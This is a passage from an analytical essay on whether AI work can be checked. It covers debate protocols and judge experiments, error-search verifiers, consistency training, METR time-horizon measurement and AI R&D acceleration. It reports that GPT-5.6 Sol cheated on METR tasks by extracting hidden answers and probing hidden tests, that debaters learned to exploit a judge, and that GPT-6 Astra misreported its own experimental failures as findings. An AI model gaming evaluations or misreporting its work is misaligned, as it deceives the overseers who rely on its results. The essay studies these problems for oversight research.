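One half of the main theorem is that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer every question its own breakdown raises and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each part has probability at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, where two thirds of them actually do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be overturned to change the conclusion, so $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are. If a conclusion needs all ten of its parts to be true, $\rho$ is 10.

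For a debate with $d$ levels below the original claim, an honest prover's average reward is at least the first amount below, and a suitable estimator can hold any prover, honest or not, to the second:

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}} \qquad\qquad \frac{P(\text{prover is correct})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

So a prover that is often wrong earns less than an honest one, as long as the error term $\eta$ is small enough. This second half doesn't require stability. If the only available argument for a true claim is too fragile, the protocol errs on the side of caution and rejects the claim.

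The guarantee takes a lot of computing for complicated arguments. With $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1/256, and $\eta$ has to be well below that. The bound on the estimator's computing grows as $1/\eta^2$, and each extra part in a breakdown multiplies the bound by more than eight.

The proof also depends on the judge's answer in the last round being correct. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, doubt that this holds for research. A debate about safety may end with a question on which experts disagree, such as how relevant one experiment is to a future model. They also object that existing methods can't combine large bodies of evidence whose errors are related. A prover-estimator debate can represent such relations among a few claims, but doing so for hundreds of papers would require too many resources. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability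 incorrectly, and three of the six authors found and fixed the error.

### Does debate help actual judges?

The best evidence for debate with human judges comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, with three turns of up to 100 words. Judges without expertise in the subject picked a statement, read one debate and picked again. About half of them began with a false belief about the general topic, so the experiment could show whether debate corrected judges or misled them. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single model argued for one statement, true or false, and the judge could question it.

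| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Groups that vote after a debate, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The first and last gains are statistically significant. Carro and colleagues describe the gain on related subtopics as a benefit that transfers, but it could easily be chance. The comparison with consultancy is also less clear than it looks, because the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. Based on the percentages, each condition seems to have had only 80 to 90 judges, so chance could explain the nine-point difference in final scores.

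If both kinds of mistake are equally common, debate raised the gap between the judges' true and false positive rates from −0.17 to +0.15. With these verdicts as a reward, training on the ones made without debate would teach a model to give wrong answers. Training on the ones made after debate would slowly teach it to give right answers, provided it didn't learn to exploit the judges.

AI judges gained much less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both already answered most questions correctly, so debate had more chances to mislead them than to correct them. Panels of three to seven AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy. When the panel members were copies of one model, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong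 answer did. In more varied panels, a minority with the wrong answer switched more often.

Earlier experiments suggest that debate works best when the debaters can show the judge something new. It did well when they could read a passage that the judge could not, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) attributes this to the evidence they drew from it. A 2024 study that Carro and colleagues cite found that, without hidden information, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question directly. Another study, from 2026, found that it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

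Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In another study, debate training produced less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback.

### Checking one alleged error at a time

A simpler approach uses an attacker without a defender. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses AI to filter solutions before experts read them. The filter is meant to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while losing no more than a fixed share of the correct ones.

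One model splits a solution in two, splits the halves again, and looks for errors in the whole and in every piece. In a second step, the same model classifies each alleged error 16 times as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts for any one alleged error, and the system rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold. Experts read the solutions that pass. DeepSeekMath-V2 also used a second model to check reported errors, but this system adds the systematic search and the explicit limit on lost solutions.

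Nie and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics. They used gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak open model, to simulate problems too hard for the verifier. The table gives the share of wrong solutions the system rejected when it could reject at most 5% of the correct ones. In the voting column, the same model judged each whole solution 16 times.

| Problems | Voting | Separate error checks | Separate checks, trained checker |
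|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (competition level) | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| First Proof (research level) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

Increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 barely changed the voting method's results and did not close the gap, presumably because the same model kept making the same mistakes.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same solutions they tested on. They also ran a fairer test, with a threshold based on 100 correct solutions to other Putnam problems. In that test, the untrained version rejected 45 of 58 wrong solutions and two of 50 correct ones, so the advantage seems real, at least for competition problems.

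Experts have to read every wrong solution that the filter misses. The number of solutions they read for each correct one is one divided by the filter's precision. Suppose 1% of solutions are correct and the filter keeps 95% of the correct ones. Without a filter, experts would read 100 solutions for each correct one. At the research-level rates in the table, they would read about 68 after voting, 45 after separate checks and 40 with the trained checker. The reduction is worthwhile, but experts would still spend most of their time on wrong solutions.

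When a checker rejects a correct solution, a discovery is lost, and the loss goes unnoticed because nobody reads the rejected solutions. But a checker set to never reject a correct solution can be useless as a filter. On the Putnam problems, the untrained checker could not meet that standard and still reject any wrong solutions, while the trained checker could reject 86% of them.

Nie and colleagues also used the system with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints that claimed to solve major problems. It found a mathematical mistake in every preprint, and experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions survived revision. The system also served as the verifier for an AI system that proved three open conjectures related to the Langlands program, a set of ideas connecting number theory and geometry.

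The filter has the opposite weakness to prover-estimator debate. If nobody can locate the flaw in an argument, as with the prime-number trick, the search finds no serious error, the score stays low and the argument passes.

### Rewards with no outside judge

Some training methods have no separate judge and use agreement among the model's own answers as the reward. In majority-vote training, the model answers a question many times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Attempts that match it score 1 and the rest score 0. Researchers call this test-time reinforcement learning when the model trains on the same questions it has to answer.

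If 40% of attempts give the right answer and 25% give the most popular wrong answer, the right answer wins the vote with enough attempts, and rewarding attempts that match the winner works as well as using a real answer key. If the two percentages are reversed, the popular wrong answer wins. No correct attempts are then rewarded, but 53% of the wrong ones are (40 out of 75), so training makes the right answer even rarer.

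Majority-vote training therefore mostly makes a model more consistent. If the model's most common answer is right on 70% of questions but a single attempt is right only 55% of the time, training can raise single-attempt accuracy to about 70%. It can go higher only if training on one question changes which answer the model gives most often on other questions. An outside check helps a great deal. In the mathematics study, majority-vote training nearly matched training on true answers once Lean also had to accept the result.

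Training for mutual consistency uses the relations between questions. Two different values for the same quantity can't both be right, and if plan A is better than B and B is better than C, A should be better than C. One method searches for a set of true-or-false labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. This can correct isolated mistakes, because a mistaken answer of this kind tends to contradict the answers to related questions.

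A false belief that the model holds consistently passes both tests. Bowkis and colleagues mention the luminiferous aether, the medium that most 19th-century physicists thought carried light waves. A model trained only on the physics of 1880 would answer in most attempts that the aether carries light, and its answers to related questions would be consistent with that. Consistency can't distinguish what is true from what most physicists believe, because both can give a coherent set of labels.

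Using more AI researchers does not solve the problem if they share training data and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming. Suppose the odds start even and each paper doubles the odds against scheming. If the papers are independent, together they reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. But if they all rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the chance of scheming is about 5%. Testing the theory could change that figure much more than an eleventh paper based on it.

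## Whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to the rest

Debate and consistency training are meant to supply a check where none exists. Researchers would need them less if training models on checkable tasks also made them better at everything else. Wei's law concerns only tasks that people can check, so it doesn't settle whether this happens. Some of the best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

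### Measuring ability in hours

METR describes a model by its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, however long the model takes. METR gives the model many tasks with known human times and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ is the model's horizon, the curve is

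$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The chance of success is one half when $t = h$, and $\beta$ sets how sharply it falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase per year. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

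METR's update also includes tasks that are hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

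Yet METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while it rated those of models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The newer rating is compatible with the verdict that the designs aren't worth using only if a design can clear METR's bar without being worth using. Two verbal ratings show improvement but aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

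### Why better models are harder to measure

Even on tasks with automatic scoring, METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same set-up, and calculated the time horizon in three ways.

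| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with solving a task when it only read the answer. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider the results from any of the three methods robust.

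Measuring AI on long tasks also requires knowing how long those tasks take people. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. Without enough tasks that a model fails, the upper limit of its time horizon is very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon is about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

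Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the trend less than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the growth rate.

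However, the same proportional increase in task length does not always bring the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The estimated doubling time also depends on the mix of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

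### Behind, or standing still?

Benjamin Todd accepts that models are worse at tasks that are hard to check. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026), he argues that people mistake this weakness for slow improvement, and that AI is only a couple of years behind on such tasks.

METR's scale shows how different the two situations are. Suppose the horizon on checkable tasks doubles every 3.6 months, and the horizon on harder-to-check tasks follows the same path two years later. The second horizon is then always shorter by a factor of

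$$2^{24/3.6} \approx 100$$

Even with a gap that large, models would still reach each level after a two-year wait. If the second horizon instead took 7.2 months to double, the wait would get six months longer every year. A single test can't distinguish these cases, because either could produce the same gap on the day of the test.

Todd therefore looks for trends. On Harvey LAB, a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Some of his other examples, such as book sales, measure demand as much as quality. Books that are more than a quarter AI-generated make up about 20% of titles and 10% of revenue, so on average they earn less than half as much as other books. He concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though he thinks they are probably still improving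 fast.

### Testing philosophical and experimental judgement

Todd's evidence on conceptual reasoning comes from LMCA, a benchmark from the nonprofit Redwood Research with over a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. It compares the scores models give each argument with the scores experts give. Models have improved steadily for three years, and if the trend since 2023 continues, Todd expects them to match human experts in the first half of 2028. He describes similar progress on a second Redwood test, in which models comment on research notes about AI alignment.

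Agreement with experts can be measured, though doing so is expensive. But because LMCA has only the experts' scores to compare against, it can show only a limited amount about a model that is better than the experts.

Suppose two experts judge whether arguments are sound, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 68% of arguments. A judge who was always right would agree with either expert on 80%, so a score above 68% could indicate that a judge is better than a single expert. But if the experts make the same mistakes on the same 20% of arguments, they always agree with each other, while the perfect judge still agrees with them on only 80% and so appears worse than they are. A benchmark like LMCA can therefore show that a model is less erratic than one expert, but it lowers a model's score for avoiding an error that the whole field shares.

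Sherburn's TasteVal avoids this problem because it scores results. A model designs experiments to find out how to optimise some outcome, such as another model's performance after fine-tuning. Better designs reach the same performance with less computing power. This scoring allows a model to do better than any person. According to Todd, progress on the test accelerated around the start of 2026.

TasteVal is a checkable task because its score is based on performance and computing power, even if each check is expensive. Its results show that part of research taste is easier to verify than people assumed. They are weaker evidence that skill carries over to work without a score, because the benchmark supplies the goal. On TASTE, where models predicted which safety proposals researchers preferred, the best model was right only 60% of the time.

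### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has measured its agents on tasks its own researchers assign, so the tasks aren't chosen for being easy to grade. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of these tasks that agents completed without human help (top two rows below). Fitting METR's curve through the middle of each time band gives a rough estimate of the time horizons these rates imply.

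| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours completed | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours completed | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months. In October it was only a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, and close to the two hours METR measured for o3, released in April 2025. That lag of about a year and a half fits Todd's account fairly well.

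At 80% success, the horizon hardly moved. That row is a long extrapolation from tasks of two hours or more, so it could be well off, but it is consistent with Naam's (2026) criticism of the forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* focuses on 80% success and argues that horizons inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter, and growing far more slowly, than extrapolations from METR's chart suggest. Its ratios imply a horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI.

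The success-rate threshold that matters depends on how well people can check an agent's work. An agent that succeeds half the time is very useful only if someone can tell which attempts succeeded.

Ease of checking doesn't explain all of OpenAI's results. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Engineers can test that code for speed and correctness, so writing it should be the easier skill to learn. The coding tasks may have been longer or more complicated.

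### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI, the research group behind InnovationEval, has tested models on tasks its staff do regularly. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye graded the models' output by the standards they apply to colleagues (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of their work or sent it back for revision.

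The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

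No model passed Hong's November test either. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, which was still too low to replace an employee. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose 17 points in under a month, while OpenAI's score didn't rise.

The two November leaders roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks but differ by 17 points on Epoch's own work. This suggests that benchmark ability doesn't carry over at a fixed rate, and that something else in how the companies train their models affects performance on that work.

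Hong also found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had difficulty identifying the key findings. They rated their own output above better human work. This bias is a serious problem for any plan in which a model improves by judging its own drafts, because the model would probably leave them mostly unchanged.

### How skill could carry over

Practice on mathematics and code might teach general habits of reasoning, such as breaking up a problem or noticing a contradiction. Models would then improve across many fields, but such improvement could also come from the other material developers train them on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark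 that models take without external tools, a set-up that recent training had not focused on. The comparison had only about a year of earlier data, so a real change could have gone unnoticed.

Transfer can also fail between closely related skills. For example, DeepSeek's models were still poor at grading proofs after being trained on final answers. A direct test of transfer would be to train copies of one model on different amounts of checkable mathematics, keep everything else the same, and compare them on something like LMCA.

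A model could also get more out of each piece of feedback, which would matter most where feedback is scarce. Ou's board-game results are encouraging, but the winner of a game is clear. The agents in the shadow evaluations got much less out of written criticism, and GPT-6 Astra misinterpreted the clearest signal in its own experiment.

The remaining option is to pay people to judge the work. Todd argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer. The cost depends heavily on how long each judgement takes. In the earlier laboratory example, experts spending ten minutes on each of the 480,000 attempts would need 80,000 hours. At $17 per attempt, that would cost about $8 million, which a leading company could easily afford. If each attempt were a research paper that took ten hours to assess, the total would be around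 $490 million.

A verifier trained on human grades can grade additional work, as DeepSeek's did for written proofs, but this is harder in fields where graders disagree more.

### Research at Anthropic

AI has sped up AI research despite gaps in its judgement. METR spent several months examining internal data at Anthropic and published its conclusions in November. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimates that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

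Researchers must have sped up by much more than that, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power for training. If algorithms supplied a share $s$ of the original pace and the growth in computing power stayed the same, doubling the total requires algorithmic progress to speed up by

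$$m = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

which is 3 if $s$ is a half and 2.5 if it is two thirds. Better algorithms need experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, as in the simple model Cotra uses, labour has to speed up by $m^2$, or between about 6 and 9 times. Cotra widens this to 4 to 9 times to allow for uncertainty, then settles on roughly 10 because new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about 12.

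By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup is possible only if the work that AI doesn't accelerate used to take at most a tenth of researchers' time. If Cotra's estimate is right, people at Anthropic either never spent much time on judgement and checking, now do less of it, or have AI that helps with it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described agents that carry out well-defined tasks while people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

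The doubling comes from an internal version of Epoch's index, which combines benchmark scores. Most benchmarks are easy to check, so progress on them could double while progress on everything else stayed the same. Stronger evidence may exist, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but its analysis of possible bottlenecks is also redacted. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much time Anthropic's researchers spend checking what the models produce.
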